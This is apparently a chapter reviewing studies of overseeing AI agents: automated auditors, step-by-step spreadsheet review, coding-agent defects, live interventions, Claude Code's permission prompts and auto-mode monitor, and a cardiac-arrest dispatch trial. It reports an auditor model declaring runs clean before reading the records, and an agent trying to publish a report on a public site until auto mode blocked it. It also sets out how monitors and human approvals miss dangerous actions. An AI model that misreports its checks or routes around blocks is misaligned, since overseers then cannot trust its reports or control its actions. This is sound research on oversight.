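Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tried to make automated auditors' reports checkable, so that people don't have to take them on trust. They simulated office work by teams of agents and looked for failures that arise between agents. In one simulation, several service agents could each give a customer a small credit, and company policy capped the total. The agents exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. In one run, four agents paid the same customer a total of $54.99 against a cap of $40, though each stayed within its own limit. A person approving these payments one at a time could reasonably have approved all four, since only the total broke the policy.

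An auditing agent then read the records of 100 runs from five such simulations. For every problem it reported, it had to cite the steps involved and quote them exactly, and software checked that each step existed and contained the quoted words. Of its 81 findings, 80 passed. The same model with a short free-text prompt produced 87 findings, of which 42 passed. The free-text findings averaged almost 11 quotations each but often didn't identify the step a quotation came from, so a reader would have had to search the record for it.

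The strict format made the findings easier to look up without making the auditor much better at detecting failures. With either prompt, the auditor reported a problem in all 44 runs known to contain the expected failure. A valid citation also does not prove that a finding is right. With the strict format, the auditor reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs without the expected failure. Ma and colleagues examined four of those reports in detail and judged that they described other real problems. However, they had picked the four because their evidence could be traced clearly, so the share of false alarms among the 33 is unclear.

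Human review may be unnecessary for a rule as exact as the spending cap. After the audit, a repair agent changed the payment software to add up each customer's credits before paying, and the total stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs. People are more useful for judgements that can't be reduced to a sum, such as whether a dark patch on a photograph is water.

A clean report from an automated auditor can also be worthless. When Ma and colleagues used Grok 4.20 Reasoning as the auditor, it reported problems in only 18 of the 44 runs with a known failure. Its execution trace showed that it missed the others because it issued commands to inspect the records, waited less than a second, and declared the runs clean before the results came back. A reviewer who receives a report with no findings should therefore check that the auditor opened the record.

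## Intervening while an agent works: the PISTA spreadsheet study

In two of the three Magentic-UI studies, people judged work that the agent had already finished. PISTA, a research add-in for Microsoft Excel, has people check each action before the agent takes the next one. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) argue that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better tools for reviewing finished work are not enough. They chose spreadsheets because an agent's decisions go straight into the user's cells, where plausible numbers hide the formulas behind them.

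### One task from request to correction

In one of the study's tasks, the user wants a final price for every order, a summary of how the costs are distributed, and colour-coding. The prices are on a separate sheet.

PISTA first lists the actions it plans to take and the decisions the user may want to make herself, such as how to treat missing values. She can edit, add or remove items. PISTA then writes the price formula and pauses. It pauses whenever it changes data or a formula, or makes a choice that affects later steps, and it groups smaller operations into one step. A side panel explains the step and shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. If one formula fills 500 cells, reading the formula is much quicker than checking every cell.

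Suppose the formula has also filled a row below the last order. The user can ask about the step or type a correction that applies only to it. One participant typed "apply the final price point formula for order 1 - 7". Because the cost summary depends on the prices, PISTA starts a new branch and redoes the later steps from the corrected column. It keeps the old branch, so the user can compare the two and return to the first if the correction was a mistake.

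Many of these features came from a formative study in which eight people used a simpler version to plan the restocking of a food warehouse. All of them found it useful to correct a single step, but five hesitated because they couldn't predict what would change later. Four said the computed values hid the logic. They all wanted a "second pair of eyes" to suggest what to question. Very small steps interrupted their work, while large ones were hard to check.

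### Better explanations, similar results

In the main study, 16 people, mostly graduate students, each did one task with PISTA and another with a baseline agent. The baseline, which was PISTA without its special features, changed the spreadsheet directly and then summarised its changes. Each task had five parts and was short enough to finish in 15 minutes.

| Average | Baseline | PISTA |
|---|---|---|
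| Parts of the task completed | 50% | 53% |
| Problems found per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Length of a prompt or correction | 27.6 words | 12.9 words |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 2.94 | 4.38 |

Sabouri and colleagues report statistically significant differences only for the last two rows. The first row amounts to about 42 of 80 parts completed with PISTA and 40 with the baseline. The second row includes problems that the tool itself pointed out. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so the catch rate is unknown.

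Participants seemed to understand PISTA's work better than the baseline's. They described more of its steps, reasons and formulas, whereas people using the baseline mostly described its errors. Some of this difference may come from participants repeating the explanations that PISTA displayed. Twelve of the 16 also felt a stronger sense of ownership over the spreadsheet, and they felt more in control of the agent.

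Participants also trusted PISTA more, which the researchers count as a benefit because the trust came from checking. But one participant said that this trust meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". People completed only about half of the task with either system, so the results hardly justified the extra trust.

The evidence on effort is incomplete. Participants sent fewer and shorter corrections with PISTA than with the baseline. They averaged 4.00 prompts with the baseline, but the paper gives PISTA's average as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another. Neither PISTA figure includes the work of reading each step and moving to the next. The study doesn't report how long the tasks took, so we can't tell whether stopping at each step slowed people down. Pu and colleagues built a side panel that showed the agent's decisions. With it, six of the 16 participants discovered unwanted decisions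 before the run had finished, but the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5.0 out of 7.

### Taking part or being better informed

The baseline in the PISTA study lacked the pauses, but it also lacked the explanations, formulas, suggested questions, single-step corrections and branches, any of which could have produced the benefits. The study therefore doesn't show that people have to take part while the agent works.

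A third condition could have separated the effect of pausing from the effect of the explanations and tools. The agent would finish the task, and the user would then go through the same steps with both. If people did equally well, better review afterward would be enough. The researchers say participants caught errors they would have missed in a later review, but they base this on interviews, not a test. Several participants credited the list of decisions that PISTA shows before it starts, and that list would also work with an agent that never paused.

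Spreadsheets are also a weak test of live correction, because a user can usually undo a mistake after the run. Timing matters much more for the care home, where nobody can correct the route once the bus has entered the underpass.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of participation. All 248 participants judged an agent's plans and results. One group could also edit the plan, another could approve or replace each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 and carried out six everyday tasks with simulated services. The table shows how often the result was correct in three of the tasks and on average.

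| Task | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges, flawed plan | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Weekday alarms, correct plan | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan, correct plan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Involvement helped most when people could change the stage that contained the error. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one. Some people fixed this by editing the plan. The trip plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could correct this only if they controlled its actions. More than three-quarters of the trips still went wrong. The alarm plan needed no fixes, and editing it made the results significantly worse.

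Involvement also did not lead to well-placed trust, which He and colleagues define as trusting correct work and distrusting incorrect work. People's trust in the plan was well placed about 50% of the time in every group, and their trust in the execution about 65%. For the three flawed plans, trust was well placed only 3% to 27% of the time, depending on the task and group, so most people trusted a plan they should have questioned. Involvement also increased their workload. Current agents make fewer planning errors than GPT-3.5, but their remaining flaws may be just as plausible.

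### Silent defects in code

People can be very active and still miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible failure, which the automatic checks caught and a comment pointed out. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. Participants could question the agent, edit its code and run their own tests before submitting it. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

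Participants easily identified the visible failures, but they left 43 of the 71 silent defects unresolved (61%). In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The share they resolved varied from 8% to 75% depending on the task, while average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5. A single catch rate, like the 0.6 in the flood example, therefore leaves out large differences between errors.

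In the task with the 75% rate, the agent had to add up gym members' charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily expose it.

The researchers traced how far participants got with each of the 71 defects:

| Stage reached | Defects |
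|---|---|
| Did more than run the required check | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28. They most often failed because their checks didn't target the right thing. In 23 cases, they only repeated an example or asked the agent in general terms to check its own work. PISTA's suggested questions might help here if they point to the right risk. Participants who recognised a defect usually fixed it, unlike the three Magentic-UI users who noticed that the aquarium price was an estimate but never found the correct answer.

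Experience with Python helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants spent longer on the tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes on average) than on those where they missed it (5.8 minutes). They also spent a larger share of that time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. The amount of typing and mouse movement didn't distinguish the two outcomes once the researchers accounted for time.

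Eye tracking was less useful. Across all participants, successful checks involved fewer and smaller eye movements. But among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed another, these differences disappeared, except for the difference in how often their eyes came to rest, which reversed. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish successful checks either. Self-ratings were more useful. Those 16 people rated their own thoroughness almost one point higher, out of 5, on the task where they caught the defect. A manager could compare a reviewer's ratings with that reviewer's usual ratings, but not with colleagues' ratings, because people used the scale differently.

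A visible failure may also briefly make people more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive.

### When stepping in makes things worse

The alarm task shows that people can spoil a correct plan. Two studies that used AI supervisors instead of people measured the effect of interventions more directly.

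*ReplayRCA* tests interventions on agents that handle refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. The software restores the shop to its exact state before a chosen step, substitutes the supervisor's action and lets the agent continue alone. It does this five times, then five more times with the agent's original action. If the agent succeeds in four of the five runs with the correction and one of the five without it, the correction is credited with raising the success rate by 60 percentage points. The comparison prevents a supervisor from getting credit when the agent would have recovered anyway.

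Five AI models supervised 87 runs live, of which 62 were heading for failure. The models didn't know which runs these were, and they could replace one action per run, just before the agent did something irreversible. On the failing runs, they raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points. They also intervened unnecessarily in 1 to 8 of the 25 good runs, with almost no effect on the results. The effect may have been small partly because the researchers kept only good runs that still succeeded at least 80% of the time when restarted, which makes them hard to break. The average run had 17 points at which a supervisor could intervene, so a person who spent a minute on each would need 17 minutes per run.

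The clearest harm came in a second test, where 13 models each read a failed run and proposed one correction. In one run, the agent had paid the right refunds but hadn't sent the customer a complete email. Nine models corrected the email, and with each of their corrections the agent succeeded in at least four of five attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a correct refund of €2.66 to €12.26. The agent failed all five attempts with this change, but succeeded in three of five without it.

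Explaining a failure was also different from preventing one. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections added 45 points when a run was already known to have failed, but only 31 points when it supervised the same runs live. It often stepped in early to make the agent read a document, but left the later decision to the agent. In PISTA, too, a person who can explain an agent's work well might still not stop its next mistake.

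Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small AI critic to predict when an agent would fail. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic would correctly rank the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. Yet on a set of questions that require several facts, its interventions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38.5% even under the least harmful settings. Two other agents lost between 0 and 2 points under such settings.

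The explanation is the same trade-off as in the formula for reviewing stages, applied to whole runs. Intervention helps only if q > d/(r + d), where q is the share of runs that fail without it, r is the share of those failing runs that it rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it breaks. In a pilot with simulated household tasks, q was 0.89, r about 0.12 and d about 0.56. The threshold was about 0.82, so intervention helped slightly, because the agent nearly always failed without it. At those rates, intervention would have broken far more runs than it rescued for an agent that succeeds most of the time.

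Better predictions would not have solved the problem. One agent's success rate fell from 57% to 51% when the critic interrupted it, and to 49% when it was interrupted equally often at random. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions at the first two steps, when the agent often abandoned a correct answer and started an unnecessary search. On the question set, even a critic that knew exactly which runs would fail could have added only about 4 to 8 points, while always choosing the better of two finished runs would have added 7 to 11. For these agents, better review of finished runs could have helped more than live correction, which is evidence against a general rule that people must intervene during the run.

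These critics mostly told the agent that it was likely to fail, without saying what was wrong. A coordinator who draws the missing water on the flood map gives the system a fact it can use, which is probably safer than telling it to try again. But more detail doesn't always help. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, the most sensitive agent's success rate fell further, from 37% to 25%. They recommend testing 50 to 100 tasks with and without intervention before relying on it. An emergency service could run the same trial with its human reviewers and count how many runs they rescue and how many they spoil.

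## Approving each command: Claude Code

Anthropic has tested human reviewers on one of the simplest checkpoints in use, a yes-or-no question before each command. Its coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a developer's own computer. Commands are typed instructions that do things like install software, copy data or delete it. In manual mode, Claude Code stops before most of these actions, shows the developer what it is about to do and waits for her to approve or refuse. This request for approval is called a permission prompt.

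The prompt lets the user approve or reject each command, but often gives little idea of what the command would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, gives the example of a command that runs a script called setup.py. Approving this routine-looking command authorises whatever code the script contains. User review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effects clear (some incidents involved both).

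### From prompts to an automated check

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and warned that repeated approvals lead to approval fatigue. Developers who wanted fewer interruptions could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes effort to set up, or turn off all prompts. Auto mode was meant as a compromise, with a second AI model reviewing actions in the user's place.

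Claude Code can read files and edit the project's files without review. Commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to the reviewing model, which first gives a quick yes or no. This first pass is designed to err towards flagging, and it wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. The model then reasons only about the flagged actions, which cut the wrong blocks to 0.4%. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. AISI found that a monitor missed more violations when it also read the reasoning, which supports that choice.

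When auto mode blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual prompts. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, as it had announced a week earlier in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Large business customers and people who use Claude through other companies' cloud services still had to switch it on. In October, Anthropic said the default would soon extend to most of its Claude apps on the same three plans. By early December, according to the documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude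 Code started in auto mode on every plan, in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. Users can switch back to manual mode, and administrators can choose a different default.

Anthropic had both commercial and safety reasons for the change, since an agent that doesn't stop for approval can work for hours. But many users had already stopped approving each command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off, and 62% of users had at some point either started a session this way or turned off prompts for a type of command. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes the general point that when approval is a formality, an agent is more autonomous in practice than the policy describes.

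### Why people reject more plans than commands

By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Yet they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic concludes that people scrutinise plans more closely and approve many commands by reflex.

A developer sees one plan for a task but may see dozens of commands. The plan is also written in ordinary language, so she can compare it with what she wants, whereas to judge a command she has to know what it does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and marked-up file changes as the most informative things agents ask people to approve, and a single line of raw command text as the least. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. Their repeated approvals may therefore reflect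 tiredness or deadlines rather than growing trust.

But the two percentages measure different things. A plan covers a whole task and a prompt covers one command. If a developer rejects 3% of commands, independently of one another, the chance that she rejects at least one in a task with 16 commands is

1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 0.39

This equals the rejection rate for plans. Measured per task, the gap could disappear.

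People may also reject a plan without finding a mistake in it. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated planning as a negotiation, questioning the agent's choices and asking for further drafts. Many rejections may be requests for another draft. A reviewer can also read every command carefully and still approve nearly all of them. If one command in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. The people who ask for a plan may also be more cautious than average, or have harder tasks.

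Even a developer who reads a plan closely may adopt the agent's view of it. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an invented advice programme for farms. For each of four decisions about method, the researchers randomly assigned the agent to favour one of two reasonable options. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When the agent argued against a preference an analyst had already expressed, the analyst switched in 60% of cases, compared with 6% when it agreed, according to the Romanian news agency report *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the researchers had told it to argue its side. But an approved plan is still weak evidence that the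 developer independently reached the same judgement.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Users supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

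Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy as users gain experience, from approving each action before it happens (in the loop) to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong (on the loop). That is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users are paying closer attention. Someone who approves each command can stop the agent by refusing, and so has less need to interrupt. Manual approval was also the default at the time, and some people may have changed the setting simply out of preference.

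Users often interrupted Claude for reasons other than catching errors. The Decoder reports that users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

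*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. More often, they let the agent finish and then sent a correction. Correcting the agent afterward works for code that a developer can still change, but it is too late if a command has deleted the only copy of a file.

### The planted command

To test whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's decision, and auto mode evaluated the same commands.

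The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both the testers and auto mode had to approve each command, the catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely higher than with auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful where auto mode failed.

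Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate didn't change. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people rather than the same person over time. If slower or less skilled testers had longer sessions, that could explain part of the decline.

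With more than 1,000 testers, chance is a minor concern, and the 95% interval for the overall human rate is about 11.5% to 15.7%. It is harder to know how far the result applies to developers at work. The testers weren't using their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. They didn't know the study was about dangerous commands, whereas participants in the third Magentic-UI study knew they had to judge whether answers were right and caught 54% of the wrong ones.

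Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the comparison, so a replication by an outside group would be valuable. Its evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions flagged by its safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

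The automated check's rate of wrong blocks is only 0.4%, but the March version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, someone who asks Claude to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

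Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. People caught little in the experiment, but it doesn't show how well an engineer would do if she knew that the next change could take down a payment system. Her situation is very different from that of a tester answering a fiftieth routine prompt.

### Bainbridge's irony

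Mitchell and colleagues propose a different response to the same approval fatigue. In an August 2026 paper, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because poorly designed prompts exhaust a person's attention and long reliance on automation weakens the skills she needs to judge what the system does. They think designers must support her attention as seriously as they support the agent's abilities.

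They trace the argument to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*. As automation takes over more of a task, the operator practises less and loses touch with what is happening. She has to step in less often, but in more difficult situations, so she is least prepared when she is most needed. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had a similar problem. She wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, and spent a long time working out the agent's code because she hadn't written it.

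Mitchell and colleagues add a risk that Bainbridge's operators didn't face, which comes from training AI models on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, this training may teach the agent to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, making problems even harder for the next reviewer to notice. The paper presents this loop as a possibility, not as something researchers have observed in a deployed agent.

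Some evidence suggests that scrutiny declines over months as well as within a session. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, the rate rose for 65% and fell for 35%. An analysis of the reviewers' comments pointed more towards habit than towards trust earned by better code.

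Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both developers and employers. Developers could have the software ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's, or group related actions so that reviewers can judge them together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have people regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

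One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions when a plan is already running. They also reply that better displays will help but won't solve the problem, because displays can't eliminate the fatigue of a long session.

### Supporting the reviewer or replacing her

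In Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5%. Fatigue would produce such a drop, so the result supports part of this diagnosis. But fatigue can't be the main problem, because even fresh testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Breaks and rotation could at best have raised the others' catch rate back to about 17%.

Design probably matters more, but the experiment did not test it. Anthropic compared auto mode with its existing approval prompt, not with one that lists the files a command would delete. A better prompt might have raised the human catch rate considerably, though the rate would have to rise more than sixfold to match auto mode. Mitchell and colleagues also have not tested whether their proposals, taken together, help people catch agents' errors. Recording a view first may protect less than it seems to, because Anthropic's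 analysts often gave up a stated preference when the agent disagreed.

Dhanorkar and colleagues offer a less demanding standard. Their interviews from the summer of 2025 suggest that developers check an agent's work more closely when the stakes are higher. One read and approved every line of serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Others skimmed the agent's changes or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some also trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month before, because every line "looked legit".

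Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That is a fair defence of skimming a prototype, but not of deferring to the agent in an unfamiliar language, where the developer has no basis for judging the result. Relying on tests is only as safe as the tests are thorough, and the silent defects in the Python experiment passed the automatic checks.

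For routine commands, the automated check is the better choice on the present evidence. It caught far more than people did and didn't get worse as the session went on. It is also compatible with Mitchell and colleagues' list, which includes machine checks for matters that require no judgement and limits on what an agent may do without approval. The two approaches conflict mainly over what is left for the person to do. In auto mode, she may go weeks without reviewing a command and then get a prompt only because the check has blocked several in a row. Bainbridge warned about leaving people with such rare, difficult cases.

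It would make more sense to ask people for information they have and the check lacks. A developer knows whether "clean up the PR" included overwriting the shared history, and can answer in seconds if the prompt is clear. Anthropic tried to make the check identify consent more accurately by rewriting its instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

Auto mode wouldn't protect the care home if the map was wrong, and neither would a rule that keeps the bus off roads marked as flooded. Saving a route to a file is harmless, so auto mode's check would allow it.

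## Emergency calls: the Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial

Claude Code waits for as long as a developer takes to answer a permission prompt, but emergency dispatchers have to act quickly. When someone's heart has stopped, each minute without cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR, mainly chest compressions) lowers the chance of survival. Researchers in Copenhagen tested whether software that analyses emergency calls as they happen could help dispatchers recognise a cardiac arrest. Here the software checks the dispatcher's work, but the dispatcher still has only seconds to decide whether to trust the software.

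### From the call to the alert

Dispatchers, about 70% of them nurses and the rest paramedics, handle Copenhagen's medical calls to 112, the emergency number. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025), the software transcribes the conversation and passes the text to a classifier. Every second, the classifier recalculates the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. When the probability passes a threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen.

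*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) points out that the alert doesn't show which words triggered it or how confident the software is. Under the protocol, the dispatcher asks the caller again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. She can then dismiss the alert, or send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor and talk the caller through CPR. Survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without CPR.

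Cardiac arrest is hard to recognise by phone because the dispatcher relies on a bystander, often a frightened relative, who may describe what sound like signs of life. *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (Alfsen, Møller and colleagues, 2015) lists agonal breathing among the known obstacles. These gasps can continue after the heart has stopped, and a caller may report them as breathing. According to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), Copenhagen's dispatchers missed about 25% of arrests.

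### What the trial found

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The researchers randomised individual calls, so the same dispatchers worked both with and without alerts. The software processed 169,049 calls, about three-quarters of the total, because its undersized servers were sometimes down. It flagged 5,847 calls as possible cardiac arrests, of which 5,242 were eligible. Dispatchers saw the alert in 2,581 of these. In the other 2,661, the software recorded when the alert would have appeared but didn't show it.

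The researchers then compared the calls with the national cardiac arrest registry and excluded 4,588, mostly false alarms. They also excluded calls in which someone had started CPR before phoning. This left 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
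| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences is statistically significant. On average, dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared, and 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared.

The alerts may still have improved recognition. Based on the trial's counts, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1.6 percentage points worse with alerts to 6.8 points better. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so alerts could add at most 9.5 points. The same dispatchers handled both groups of calls, so they may have learned from the alerts and done better when none appeared.

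### Why a better detector changed so little

Of the 1,110 confirmed arrests in the calls the software processed, it flagged 85.0% and dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But it could raise alerts only for arrests it had detected, and dispatchers recognised most of those anyway. Hildt notes that the dispatchers and the software tended to miss the same patients.

Dispatchers missed 22 of the 318 arrests in the alert group. They would have missed about 30 at the rate seen without alerts, so the alerts may have helped them recognize about eight more, though the difference could be due to chance. If they had accepted every alert, they would also have recognized the 22 they missed, and recognized arrests about 20 seconds sooner on average.

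Dispatchers had good reason not to do that, because 4,283 of the 5,242 alerts (82%) were false. The software wrongly flagged only 2.6% of calls that weren't cardiac arrests, but arrests make up less than 1% of calls, so most alerts were still false. When dispatchers suspected an arrest themselves, they were right 56% of the time.

Still, the false alarms would have required fewer extra ambulances than one might expect from the 82%, because dispatchers had already sent the full cardiac arrest response to about two-thirds of them. If dispatchers had accepted every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest. That is 2.7% more than the service sent anyway. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances are free and on how many of the 54 patients would have survived, which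 the trial didn't measure.

Dispatchers recognised more than 90% of the arrests in both groups but started CPR instructions in only about 63%, so missed arrests were not the only obstacle. Some callers couldn't reach the patient, and a better alert wouldn't have helped them.

Nobody has established why dispatchers didn't act on more of the alerts. Hildt found no empirical study of the question. Blomberg and colleagues think they should have trained the dispatchers more. The published results don't separate alerts that dispatchers considered and rejected from alerts they never read while talking to the caller.

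### Trials and deployments since

Copenhagen put the software into regular use in autumn 2020. Its developers had trained it on calls from 2014, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate current AI would be. The trial's findings about the dispatchers' behaviour are more relevant today, and later research has added little to them.

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, September 2026) reviewed 18 studies published since January 2021. Only two were randomised trials, the Copenhagen trial and one by Spangler and colleagues, which tested software that ranks patients by risk when ambulances are scarce. Staff in the Spangler trial prioritised patients correctly in 68.3% of cases with the software and 62.5% without it, but Lee and colleagues judged the trial to have a high risk of bias. The review left out preprints and conference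 papers, so it may have missed a trial.

Two other studies in the review looked back at cardiac arrest software already in use. In Sweden, the software recognised arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. In Copenhagen, a later analysis found that only 17.1% of alerts were correct, about the same as in the trial. The software often missed arrests when callers described symptoms misleadingly, reported normal breathing or faced a language barrier. Misleading signs of life also confuse dispatchers, so the software often fails on some of the calls where they need help.

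The review includes two studies of large language models, but both used written scenarios or simulated calls. A current model would probably raise fewer false alarms than the Copenhagen software, but no one has tested how dispatchers would respond to better alerts.

### Would a marked transcript have helped?

The software already produced a transcript as an intermediate step before each alert. Suppose a caller says that her husband is "snoring, but slowly", and the alert appears beside the transcript with those words marked. The dispatcher would know to ask about his breathing. If the software had instead marked "my father died last year", she could dismiss the alert at once. The main argument for showing intermediate outputs here is that four in five alerts were false, so dispatchers need a quick way to tell which to take seriously. Amann and colleagues, two of whom helped initiate the Copenhagen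 system, suggest that dispatchers probably trusted their own judgement because they had no means of assessing the software's.

There are several arguments against showing the dispatcher a transcript. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* warns that detailed explanations take up time that is scarce in an emergency. The dispatcher is already listening, talking and typing, and a transcript adds something to read. The transcript may also be wrong. Lee and colleagues report in their review that a general-purpose speech recogniser had a word error rate of 35.8% on simulated French emergency calls, compared with 16.1% for a system adapted to such calls.

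The marked words might also have had little to do with the alert, because methods for explaining a neural network usually only approximate it. Reasoning traces can be unfaithful in the same way. Amann and colleagues also cite experiments in which people given an easily understood model were less likely to notice its errors, possibly because they had too much information to process.

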